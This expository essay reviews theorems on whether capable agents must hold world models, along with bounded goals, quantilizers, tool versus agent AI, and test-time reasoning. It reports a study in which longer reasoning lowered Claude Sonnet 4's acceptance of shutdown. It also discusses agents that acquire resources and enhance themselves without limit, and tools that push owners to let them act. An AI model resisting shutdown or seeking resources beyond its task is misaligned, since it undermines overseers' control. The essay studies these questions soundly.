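Real agents tend to do well on some tasks and very badly on others, so few could stay below any useful failure rate on every goal. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only low average regret over the goals in a test, where regret is the proportion by which the agent's success rate falls short of the best possible. It also allows the agent to choose partly at random.

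Nayebi turns each goal into a bet on whether something will happen. If it will happen with probability 0.8, an agent that always bets against it has a regret of 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. An agent whose regret on such bets is 0.075 therefore bets the wrong way at most 10 per cent of the time. If the probability is 0.51, always betting the wrong way gives a regret of only 0.04. So low regret is evidence of knowledge only if the test includes enough bets that aren't close to even.

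The weaker assumption gives a weaker guarantee. In Richens and colleagues' bound, the error shrinks toward zero as goals get deeper, for any failure rate below 1. Nayebi's bound on the average error includes a term proportional to the average regret that does not shrink as goals get deeper. An agent can also have a low average error while being badly wrong about a few transitions.

What the agent must know also depends on how finely the test distinguishes probabilities. When the agent can't observe the state directly, optimal bets at even odds show only whether each probability is above or below one half. Nayebi proves that revealing more takes a range of comparisons. Suppose the courier must bet either on the hill road being open or on a lottery with a known chance of winning. With one lottery, whose chance of winning is 0.5, even an optimal courier's choices leave a typical error of up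 to 0.5 in the estimated probability that the road is open. With ten lotteries whose chances are spaced evenly between 0 and 1, the typical error is at most 0.05. The walker deciding about an umbrella needed only one such comparison.

### What an agent has to remember

Nayebi also proves that some tests make memory necessary. Suppose a notice a mile before the fork names one of the roads, and the fork looks the same every morning. The hill road is open with probability 0.85 after one version of the notice and 0.15 after the other. A courier whose memory doesn't distinguish the two versions must bet the same way after both, so the courier's average regret over them is at least 0.41, whatever the bet. A courier with lower average regret must be remembering the notice in some form.

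When a test falls into separate blocks of tasks, low overall regret also limits the share of cases the agent can confuse within each block. Nayebi calls this informational modularity. Suppose the average regret is 0.01 and the bets are as clear as the courier's. If a block makes up half of the test, the agent's memory can confuse at most about 5 per cent of the cases in it. If a block makes up 2 per cent of the test, the limit is above 100 per cent, so the agent might lack the ability entirely and still score well. The theorem doesn't show that the agent has separate modules, since one undivided memory could preserve all the distinctions.

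In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) ask when an agent must remember which of several environments it is in, if nobody tells it. Suppose the courier works in two countries with identical forks. In the first, the hill road is open on 80 mornings in 100 and the coast road on 20. In the second, the figures are reversed. A courier who always takes the hill road does as well as possible in the first country and falls short by 0.6 in the second. One who chooses at random falls short by 0.3 in both. To do better than that in both countries, the courier must arrive at the fork with something different in memory in each.

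If the hill road were the better choice in both countries, the courier could forget which country it was in, even if the countries differed in other ways. Yamin and colleagues' theorem therefore applies only where good plans must pass through the same state and require incompatible actions there.

The researchers tested this in ForkWorld, a small simulated world. The agent moves down a corridor to a fork and must then reach either the upper or the lower end, as instructed. In some episodes the "up" and "down" controls are swapped, and the agent can find out only by trying one. The researchers trained each type of agent eight times. They then checked whether a simple classifier could use the agent's internal state on a return visit to the fork to detect whether the controls were swapped. They also trained a program to predict the agent's next position from its internal state and its action.

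| Agent | Success rate | Classifier accuracy | Prediction error at the fork | Error when ignoring the internal state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Remembers the last three steps | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Recurrent network, sees positions | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Recurrent network, sees positions and actions | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.48 |

On the first visit to the fork, before any agent could have tested the controls, the classifier did no better than chance. A memoryless agent that was told about the controls succeeded every time, so the task is easy for an agent that knows which version it is in.

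The results support the theorem, but not every result in the table follows from it. The agent without memory could have succeeded half the time by picking a direction at random. It did much worse because it often hesitated at the fork, which Yamin and colleagues attribute to conflicting signals during training. A recurrent network that was given information about the controls also succeeded only 78 per cent of the time, so the recurrent agents' failures were probably due more to training than to memory.

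Of the agents in the table, the one that remembered three steps succeeded most often, but its internal state was less useful for predicting the next position than that of either recurrent network. An agent in ForkWorld needs one fact at one place, and a short record of recent moves can supply it.

### Agents that act at random or can't see where they are

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances and can see the state it is in. Santiago Cifuentes of Dovetail Research removes both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026). Cifuentes first shows that an agent that acts at random still needs a world model, provided its failure rate is below one half. This limit is necessary for either-or goals like the courier's. An agent that tossed a coin between the whistle and the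 bell would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices would reveal nothing.

The guarantee is looser when the agent randomizes. For a probability of 0.5 and 25 attempts, the error could be up to 0.18 for an agent with a failure rate of zero, compared with 0.10 without randomizing. The error still falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of attempts.

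The same bound holds even when the agent can't see the state. Cifuentes explains that this is because the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline. After giving the right signal, the agent can wander at random and will eventually make all 25 attempts without noticing any of them. It only has to get the opening bet right, and for that it needs to know the transition probability.

This result holds only if someone can set goals in terms of states the agent can't observe. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent in a world where every state looked the same could be optimal without knowing anything about the transitions. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for delay might also make the result false, because wandering at random would no longer be an optimal way to finish.

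Cifuentes's other theorem uses fewer and simpler goals. The courier's choice between whistle and bell stands for more than 33 million alternative sequences of successes and failures. Each new goal offers only two sequences, such as finding the hill road open 8 times in a row or closed 5 times in a row. When the road is open with probability 0.6, an optimal courier prefers 8 openings to 5 closures, since 0.6⁸ is about 0.017 and 0.4⁵ is about 0.010. The same courier narrowly prefers 5 closures to 9 openings. These two choices show that the probability is between about 0.581 and 0.601.

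With such goals the error falls in proportion to log n / n, which is eventually much faster than 1/√n. Cifuentes proves this only for agents that don't randomize and can see the state, so the faster rate doesn't apply to the result about hidden states. The new bound becomes tighter than Richens and colleagues' only at around 700 attempts, for an optimal agent and a probability of 0.5.

The faster rate also requires the odd ability to choose well between two nearly hopeless goals. Both of the courier's options succeed less than 2 per cent of the time, and 50 closures in a row would happen about once in 10²⁰ tries. The definition still requires a good choice because the failure rate compares the agent with the best possible agent. An agent learning from experience would almost never see either option succeed, so it would have little chance to learn which was better. The whistle and bell don't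 have this problem, because the better signal always succeeds at least half the time.

### What fewer goals require

All these conclusions depend on a wide range of goals, just as Blackwell's theorem must consider every decision problem to rank sources of information for everyone. A courier whose only goal is to deliver a parcel by noon needs to know only that the hill road is open more often than the coast road. The hill road is the right choice whether it is open on 51 mornings in 100 or on 99, so the courier's policy contains very little information about the weather.

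In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that even general agents know their environments unevenly. They consider agents whose choices depend on the current state and goal but not on earlier events. They prove that unless such an agent is optimal, no fixed limit on its failure rate holds for goals of every depth. For example, if an agent performs one step 99 per cent as well as possible, it will have only about 37 per cent of the best possible success rate on a goal that requires that step 100 times in a row.

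Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time and certify those on which the agent is competent. In a maze with 625 positions, they put a key and a door at certified transitions and a pen and paper at uncertified ones. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door, but it often went in loops when they sent it to write on the paper.

Certification requires the tester to already know the true probabilities, which makes the comparison less impressive. The researchers put the key and door where they had checked that the agent's information was good. Still, the maze shows that an agent can complete a fairly long task while being badly wrong about places the task doesn't involve.

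An agent with one final goal may face many sub-goals. Bostrom's sand-counter has to find its way around Boracay, keep its tally dry and replace worn parts, and each of these sub-goals could require it to know different transitions. The theorems would then apply to the part of the environment those sub-goals cover. They don't imply that the sand-counter must know anything about the rest.

### Is it a model that the agent uses?

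Richens and colleagues claim to prove only that the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent plans with it. Suppose someone wrote out a table with the right opening signal for every either-or goal. An observer could read the transition probabilities off the table, so it would contain a world model in the theorem's sense. But an agent could use the table without predicting anything, and the table wouldn't help with a goal that wasn't listed.

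Virgo and colleagues treat a model as something an observer attributes to an agent. They prove that whenever an agent regulates something successfully, an observer can interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as it receives new input. This holds even for a doorstop, which the observer can interpret as always believing that the world is in one of the states where the door stays open. They regard this model as trivial because the beliefs never change. It is much more natural to take beliefs seriously when they change in response to evidence, as a detective's do when ruling out suspects.

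The procedure recovers the true probabilities from the table of signals, which it couldn't do from an agent with a constant policy, such as the doorstop. But the theorems are about information, and an agent also needs some way to turn what it knows into action. Richens and colleagues note that an agent that plans badly, and so fails at the goals, might know more than their procedure reveals. To find out whether a particular network uses a model, researchers would have to look inside it, for instance by altering its representation of the world and checking whether its behaviour changes to match.

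Nayebi proves that even perfect transition probabilities don't in general settle what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. In storm country exactly one road is open each morning, the hill road with probability 0.6 and the coast road with probability 0.4. The same probabilities would be correct in a country where the roads closed independently. A courier who got stuck on the hill road would have got through on the coast road in storm country, but would have had only a 40 per cent chance in the other country. Richens and colleagues observe that adapting to a changed environment takes more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

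### Which assumptions fail in real environments

The 2026 papers relax several of the original assumptions by allowing agents to randomize, see only part of their surroundings and do badly on some goals. Two other assumptions seem harder to give up. One is that the transition probabilities stay the same. If the hill road were repaired after the courier's tenth attempt, the 25 attempts would no longer reveal a single probability, and an agent could fail because its information was out of date.

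The theorems also assume that the agent can always return and try again. They don't cover environments where a failure can be permanent, such as a hill road where a courier could fall and die, although knowing a probability in advance is especially useful there. Richens and colleagues suggest that this kind of danger could have led animals to evolve world models, since an animal that might not survive a mistake has to get new tasks right the first time. That is possible, but their proof shows only what an animal would need to be competent at many long tasks. It doesn't show that animals face enough such tasks for the benefits of that competence to outweigh its drawbacks.

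Unlike the theory of bounded optimality, the results also put no limit on the agent's computing power. Even someone who knows the probability of success has to calculate whether 25 attempts will probably yield more than 14 successes.

In many real environments, nobody could learn all the transition probabilities beforehand. Richens and colleagues argue that no agent can guarantee good performance on a wide range of long tasks in such environments, and that an agent there will have to do some of its learning while it acts. The ability it needs may be learning from a few attempts, and how useful that is will depend on how many attempts it can make.

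## Does a limited task need only limited ability?

Gallow and Bostrom each describe a very capable agent with a modest goal. Such a goal doesn't seem to require a powerful mind, yet one of the two agents still has a use for something more, while the other doesn't.

### A quart of milk and 32 paperclips

Gallow supposes that Sia, the superintelligent agent from earlier examples, wants only to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Sia can do this without enhancing its cognition, and stopping to enhance it would only delay the milk.

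Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications. Each test is worth much less than the one before, but the agent keeps testing and acquiring resources for more tests as long as this has no relevant downside and no other action has a higher expected utility.

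Whether Gallow is right about the milk depends on how long an enhancement takes. Suppose the errand takes 20 minutes and a better route planner would save 3 of them. If Sia needs 10 minutes to install the planner, the milk arrives 7 minutes later. If Sia needs only 1 minute, the milk arrives 2 minutes earlier, so Sia should install the planner first. An ordinary trip to a shop leaves little time to save, but a machine that can improve itself quickly could have good reason to do so before a difficult errand.

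Sia also still has reasons to act after delivering the milk, because it can't be completely certain that it succeeded. Sia may have gone to the wrong house, or the carton may contain cream. Checking no longer delays the delivery, and if Sia finds a mistake, it can still bring the right milk, since a late delivery is better than none. Sia is then in much the same position as the agent with 32 paperclips. If the goal were to deliver the milk within ten minutes, nothing Sia learned after ten minutes could help it achieve that goal.

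### When an agent stops checking

Suppose the paperclip agent gets 1 for making 32 good paperclips and 0 otherwise. There is a 1 per cent chance that it has made a mistake, and each check halves that chance because the agent corrects any mistake it finds. The first check raises expected utility by 0.005, the second by 0.0025, the third by 0.00125 and the fourth by 0.000625. If checking does not itself lower utility, every check is worth doing and the agent never stops. If each check lowers utility by 0.001, the agent stops after three, because the fourth would lower utility by more than it raises it.

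| Conditions | Number of checks | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| Checks are free | No end | Approaches 1 |
| Each check costs 0.001 | 3 | 0.9988 |
| Each check costs 0.000001 | 13 | 0.999999 |
| Free checks, with time for only five before a deadline | 5 | 0.9997 |
| Free checks, and 0.999 is certain enough | 4 | 0.9994 |
| Free checks, and 0.95 is certain enough | 0 | 0.99 |

Every row has the same goal of 32 paperclips, so limiting the goal does not by itself limit the effort. The agent stops checking because of a penalty for further checking, a deadline, or a level of certainty that it accepts as enough.

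Even a tiny drawback to each check can make the agent stop checking. Making the drawback a thousand times smaller adds only ten more checks. But it has to matter to the agent, and an agent that cares only about paperclips doesn't mind using up electricity. The drawback could be time taken from a second goal, which is one reason people rarely count their paperclips four times. It could also be a risk to the paperclips. If each check had a 0.001 chance of ruining one beyond repair, the agent would again stop after three.

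Bostrom expects the cost of acquiring resources to keep falling as technology improves, so an agent might keep refining its work indefinitely despite steeply diminishing returns. For example, if the first check costs 0.001 and each later check costs half as much as the one before, every check adds five times what it costs. The agent therefore never stops checking, although all its checks together cost only 0.002.

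Endless checking can also give an agent a use for greater cognitive ability. The first check takes only counting, but later ones have to rule out less obvious mistakes, such as a faulty camera or a false memory, and a better reasoner would be more able to think of these and test for them. Bostrom suggests that even a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet could use resources from elsewhere to build computers that worked out better ways of using the planet. Drexler (2019) recalls in *Reframing Superintelligence* that around 1990 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said an agent could pursue the best possible game of chess by turning everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. Although a game of chess is small and short, the goal of playing the best possible one sets no limit on how much thought could go into it.

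### Tasks that an agent can finish

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed giving advanced AIs only goals that they can finish. *Task (AI goal)*, a page on Arbital, a website he helped found, defines a task as a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded region for a limited time with limited effort.

Its main example comes from the Disney cartoon in which Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron. Suppose the outcome is worth 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 per cent full by one o'clock, and 0 otherwise. This goal concerns a single cauldron, has a deadline and can't be worth more than 1. A broomstick that maximizes expected utility will still flood the workshop. Its cameras or memory might be faulty, so adding another bucket always makes it slightly more likely that the cauldron is full, and the deadline doesn't limit how hard the broomstick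 works before one o'clock.

Arbital suggests that the broomstick should instead accept any policy with an expected utility of at least 0.95. It would then have no reason to do more once it was reasonably sure of success. But the rule still allows it to do more, since flooding the workshop also passes the threshold. A component of the broomstick might also have an unlimited goal of its own, such as using memory as efficiently as possible, so the designers would have to limit every component as well as the whole.

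Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* extends the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can handle a very wide range of problems. A task-directed AGI follows a series of human orders, each limited in scope, and can ask its user about anything ambiguous. Its makers could in principle give it only as much power as those orders require, if they can solve the safety problems involved. But an AI that pursued long-term goals on its own would presumably improve itself as much as it could.

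An AI can be limited in what it is able to do or in what it tries to do, and Arbital's *Limited AGI* treats a focus on tasks as a mixture of both. For example, an AI might be unable to model people's minds in detail, or it might be able to but have no reason to.

In the comments on the page about task-directed AGI, one commenter doubts that an AI could carry out instructions safely unless it could predict its user well, because it has to know what the user would regard as harm. Another replies that an AI could make a burrito with few side effects without predicting what people would think about the long-term impact of AI burrito-making on society. It could report any large effects it expected and let the user judge them. This reply is convincing for burritos, but in a project with thousands of effects, somebody would have to decide which ones to report, and that seems to require some of the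 understanding the AI was supposed to do without. The first commenter also objects that consulting people about every medium-term or long-term decision would soon take an impractical amount of their time.

Severe limits on ability can also make a machine useless. Yudkowsky and alexei, in *Relevant limited AI*, consider an AI that can only output proofs of theorems that people give it. A simple program checks each proof, reports whether it is valid and discards it. Such a machine has few opportunities to do damage, but it could prevent a catastrophe only if somebody knew of a theorem whose confirmation would help. They say it is an open problem to propose an AI that is limited enough to be much safer but can still do something as valuable as that.

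### Choosing among fairly ordinary actions

An agent that accepts 0.95 as good enough might reach it by building a second agent that has no limit. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarizes a design by its researcher Jessica Taylor that may avoid this. Taylor's "quantilizer" starts with a probability for each action, such as how likely a person would be to take it. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top part of the ranking. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10 per cent.

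Suppose people fill cauldrons in 1,000 equally common ways, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. The score depends only on the water in the cauldron, so opening a sluice that floods the workshop scores highest.

| Rule | Average score | Chance of the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Act as people do | 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 0.95 | 1% |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 0.995 | 10% |
| Always take the highest score | 1 | 100% |

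Going from the top 10 per cent to the top 1 per cent improves the average score by only 0.045, but it makes the flood ten times as likely. Taylor proves a general limit: on average, a 0.1-quantilizer does at most 10 times as much harm as the original mix of actions, and a 0.01-quantilizer does at most 100 times as much. No other strategy with the same guarantee has a higher expected utility.

The design also restrains cognitive enhancement. People asked for water hardly ever respond by redesigning their own minds, so a quantilizer that starts from human behaviour would hardly ever do so either. For the same reason, it would seldom build an agent that accepts no limits. But it may still need great ability to predict which ordinary actions will work best, so the design limits what an agent does with its intelligence more than how much intelligence it can use.

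A quantilizer has as much difficulty reaching rare good actions as rare bad ones. If one in a million of the things people would try could cure a disease, a 0.01-quantilizer would choose a cure at most once in 10,000 attempts. The design therefore suits tasks that people already do fairly well. Small risks also add up over repeated choices. If each choice carries a 1 per cent chance of a flood, the risk over 100 independent choices is 63 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent for imitating people. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and that much depends on how the designer specifies the original mix of actions.

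### Narrow services and broad knowledge

Drexler would replace the single general agent with a large collection of AI services, each doing a bounded job such as translating a text or designing a part. A system that translates a sentence has no goal beyond that sentence, however intelligent it is, so improving itself or acquiring resources would only waste effort. When computing power costs money, Drexler expects developers to reduce waste further by optimizing each system for its task, which removes the abilities that the task doesn't use.

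No single service would need every ability, but customers would keep asking for new services, so something must be able to add new abilities. Drexler assigns this job to the research and development process, which consists of bounded tasks like designing or testing a network. Bostrom gave a somewhat similar role to intelligence amplification, the skill from which an AI could develop all the others. In Drexler's proposal, the skill belongs to an industry instead of an agent, so a translation system, for example, never has to improve itself.

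A bounded task can require very broad knowledge. Drexler points out that matching a skilled human translator would require an understanding of human motives, cultural references, sport and technical subjects. A translation system takes in one piece of text and produces another, which limits its effects but not the knowledge it needs. The courier who had to deliver a parcel by noon needed to know only which road was open more often. A translator also has just one goal, but needs much broader knowledge because the next sentence might be about anything.

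A system can know many subjects without being much larger. Drexler describes a network that Google trained to translate between 12 pairs of languages. It had 278 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a network has learned. Google's model for a single pair had at least as many, and the 12-pair network translated nearly as well as the best single-pair models. Twelve separate networks of that size would have had about 3.3 billion parameters in total. Another Google system had 137 billion parameters, with different parts specialized in different kinds of text, and lost little computational efficiency despite its size.

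These results weaken the comparison with racing cars, because two translation tasks can share most of a network in a way that a car and a bus can't share a body. The leading AI systems have since become more general instead of splitting into narrow services. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a processor for language models, reports that a single model, Gemini 2.5, improves at competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science when it has more time to think.

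Whether one general system is cheaper than many fitted ones depends on how much work there is. Suppose a system fitted to one kind of job costs 1 to build and 0.1 to run for every thousand jobs, while a general system costs 5 to build and 0.3 per thousand jobs. For a single kind of job, the fitted system is always cheaper. For 12 kinds of job, the general system is cheaper until the total reaches 35,000 jobs. After that, its higher running costs outweigh the saving from building only one system. An organisation with many small, varied tasks might therefore use far more ability than any one of them needs, because it already has a general system.

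### The case for more capable agents

Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that limited systems will lose to more autonomous ones. A tool AI only provides information and leaves people to decide what to do with it, as Google Maps does when it suggests routes, while an agent AI acts on its own.

Part of the argument is economic. If a human supervisor takes up half the time a trading system spends on each decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the system's speed. Removing the supervisor removes that limit. Branwen also describes chess tournaments in which people played with computer help. The human partners helped a great deal at first, but from about 2007 their mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

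Branwen also argues that being able to act makes an AI more intelligent, because it can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute, and when to consult a database or run an experiment. These choices help even if its job is only to answer questions.

Branwen offers a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always behave like a tool by only communicating, so it does as well as the tool where actions are useless and can do better where they help. Good's theorem rests on a similar idea, that an agent can ignore whatever it learns. Branwen adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting and enough time for exploration to be worthwhile, which a single trip for milk doesn't provide.

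The proof also compares acting with not acting, rather than general ability with specialised ability. A system that only plays chess could choose its own practice games and so gain many of the advantages Branwen lists. Another of Branwen's examples suggests that a little choice may be enough. When customers join the shorter of two queues instead of a queue picked at random, the longest expected delay falls sharply, but comparing three or more queues adds relatively little.

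Even so, a limited role may not last if people follow the AI's advice. *Tools want to become agents* considers a tool that must find the best plan for achieving a goal with its owner's resources. The tool is itself one of those resources and may be more effective than any other, so the best plan it can find may be for its owner to let it act.

### When more reasoning is wasted and when it does harm

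Researchers can measure how much thought a task needs by changing how long a language model reasons without changing the model itself. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and its effort is usually measured in tokens, or short pieces of text. Extra reasoning is wasted if the answer gets no better, and harmful if the answer gets worse. The user pays for the extra tokens in both cases. An agent with cheap computing can ignore that expense, but it can't ignore a drop in the quality of its answers.

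More reasoning often helps. *Exstill* reports that raising the effort setting of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 increased its average score on eight reasoning tests from 67.1 to 76.3 per cent, using about 2.5 times as many tokens. If a wrong answer is worth nothing, the extra effort is worthwhile only when a right answer is worth more than about 16 times the price of a low-effort attempt. A correct medical diagnosis is easily worth that much, but a correct answer to a quiz question usually isn't.

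*FutureSim* (2026), a test in which AI agents forecast world events, shows an example of wasted effort. The researchers ran GPT 5.5 at all five effort settings. Accuracy improved up to the "high" setting, where the model also made many more tool calls, but it did not improve further at the highest setting.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks on which they expected long reasoning to go wrong. In one, the model is told that it has an apple and an orange, then given irrelevant statements about probability, and then asked how many fruits it has. The answer is always two. They wrote 2,500 such questions, each with one to five distractions, and another 2,500 that used irrelevant computer code instead.

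With little or no reasoning, every model was nearly perfect on the probability version. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent on that version and to about 80 per cent on the questions with code. In their written reasoning, models identified the simple answer and then returned to the distractions, apparently to use everything in the question. OpenAI's o3 was more resistant to the distractions, and when the researchers set its reasoning effort, it improved with more reasoning on the questions with code.

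| Model and task | Change in reasoning | Accuracy | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, eight reasoning tests | Effort 25 to 100 | 67% to 76% | Gain |
| GPT 5.5, forecasting | "High" to the highest setting | No improvement | Waste |
| Claude Opus 4, counting with irrelevant probabilities | None to long | Nearly 100% to 85–90% | Harm |
| DeepSeek R1, the same with five distractions | Shortest to longest of five answers | 70% to 30% | Probably harm |

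The last row shows the most dramatic fall, but it isn't the strongest evidence. In some experiments, Gema and colleagues told the model how much to reason. In others, they set no amount, collected five answers to each question and compared the short ones with the long ones. A model may write more because its reasoning has already gone wrong, so a long wrong answer doesn't prove that the length caused the mistake. DeepSeek R1 showed no such fall when the researchers set the amount of reasoning. Claude Opus 4 did worse with more reasoning under both methods, so harm from longer reasoning is a much better explanation for its results.

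The same difference appeared in 200 logic puzzles, such as working out which position the designer occupies. When the models chose how long to reason, Claude Opus 4, o3 and DeepSeek R1 were all less accurate in their longer answers. When the researchers set the reasoning budget, Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell, then rose again, and most of o3's changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

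In another experiment, models predicted 500 students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study predicted grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it relied less on study and more on sleep and stress, which sound plausible but are much weaker predictors. Showing the model 8 or 16 other students with their grades largely removed the problem. Longer reasoning had made the predictions worse because the question alone gave the model no evidence to correct a mistaken guess.

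The theorem that free reasoning can't lower expected utility still holds, because it covers only agents that have grounds to trust how their reasoning will change their beliefs. These models resemble the courier who sometimes got confused and took the road that the forecast had ruled out. Better training can help. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) found that an untrained model's accuracy collapsed when it reasoned for longer about sound recordings. After training that rewarded good reasoning and penalized unnecessary length, accuracy peaked at 77.1 per cent with only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning. Without the penalty for length, the peak was 76.5 per cent.

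Longer reasoning also changed some preferences that models expressed. Gema and colleagues asked models how they felt about being turned off. As reasoning increased, the share of answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60 to 47 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and rose from 72 to 76 per cent for o3. Answers to a questionnaire are weak evidence about a model's goals, and most of the other safety questions showed little or no trend. But the result is a reason to test whether extra reasoning changes an agent's apparent goals, as well as whether it improves the agent's answers.

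Gema and colleagues also found that longer reasoning did no harm on several standard arithmetic tests. Results on their own tasks show that harm is possible but not that it is common, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. The 2026 results for GPT 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash show both gains and waste, but on tasks that were not designed to mislead the models.

### Matching the model and the effort to the task

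A small model can match a large one on an easy enough task. Two models with about 32 billion parameters counted fruit almost perfectly with little or no reasoning, as did the far larger DeepSeek R1. More ability could hardly have improved their scores.

*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar limit on how much computation helps. Across 19 models, accuracy on school-level mathematics stopped improving at a moderate amount of computation, below 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations per question, while accuracy on competition mathematics and graduate-level science kept improving well beyond that. The study also concluded that extra computation can't enable a model to solve a problem that is too complex for it, so thinking for longer is only a partial substitute for being more capable.

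Within those limits, a less capable model can sometimes match a more capable one by using more tokens. According to *Exstill*, Claude Opus 4.5 at medium effort matched the best score of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which costs less per token, on a test of software repairs. Opus used 76 per cent fewer tokens, so Sonnet needed about four times as many. Opus would be the cheaper way to reach that score if its price per token were less than about four times Sonnet's. So the more capable model can cost less to use even for a task that the less capable one can do.

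Developers now let users choose the amount of reasoning, and some systems set it automatically. GPT-5 sends each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, depending on the request's complexity and the tools it needs. Suppose that 80 per cent of requests are easy and the fast model always gets them right. On the other 20 per cent, the fast model is right half the time and the slow model 90 per cent of the time. The slow model costs ten times as much. If its extra reasoning is merely wasted on easy requests, the slow model also gets all of those right. If the extra reasoning does harm, suppose the slow model gets only 88 per cent of the easy requests right, which is about how far Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell when counting fruit.

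| Which model answers | Cost per request | Accuracy if extra reasoning is wasted on easy requests | Accuracy if it does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the fast model | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Always the slow model | 10 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| A router that judges 90% of requests correctly | 3.3 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| A router that is always correct | 2.8 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

A user with unlimited money can send everything to the slow model if the extra reasoning is only wasted, but still needs the router if that reasoning does harm, because always using the slow model is then less accurate than always using the fast one.

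The router must tell easy requests from hard ones, which can itself be difficult. Gema and colleagues wrote trivial questions that looked like famous puzzles. One says there is a 50.7 per cent chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Models often treated this as the well-known birthday problem and began a complicated calculation, although the answer is one. When the researchers set o3's reasoning effort, it did better after they added irrelevant sentences, probably because these made the famous puzzle harder to recognize. A router that judged questions by their appearance would make the same mistake and send the room question to the slow model.
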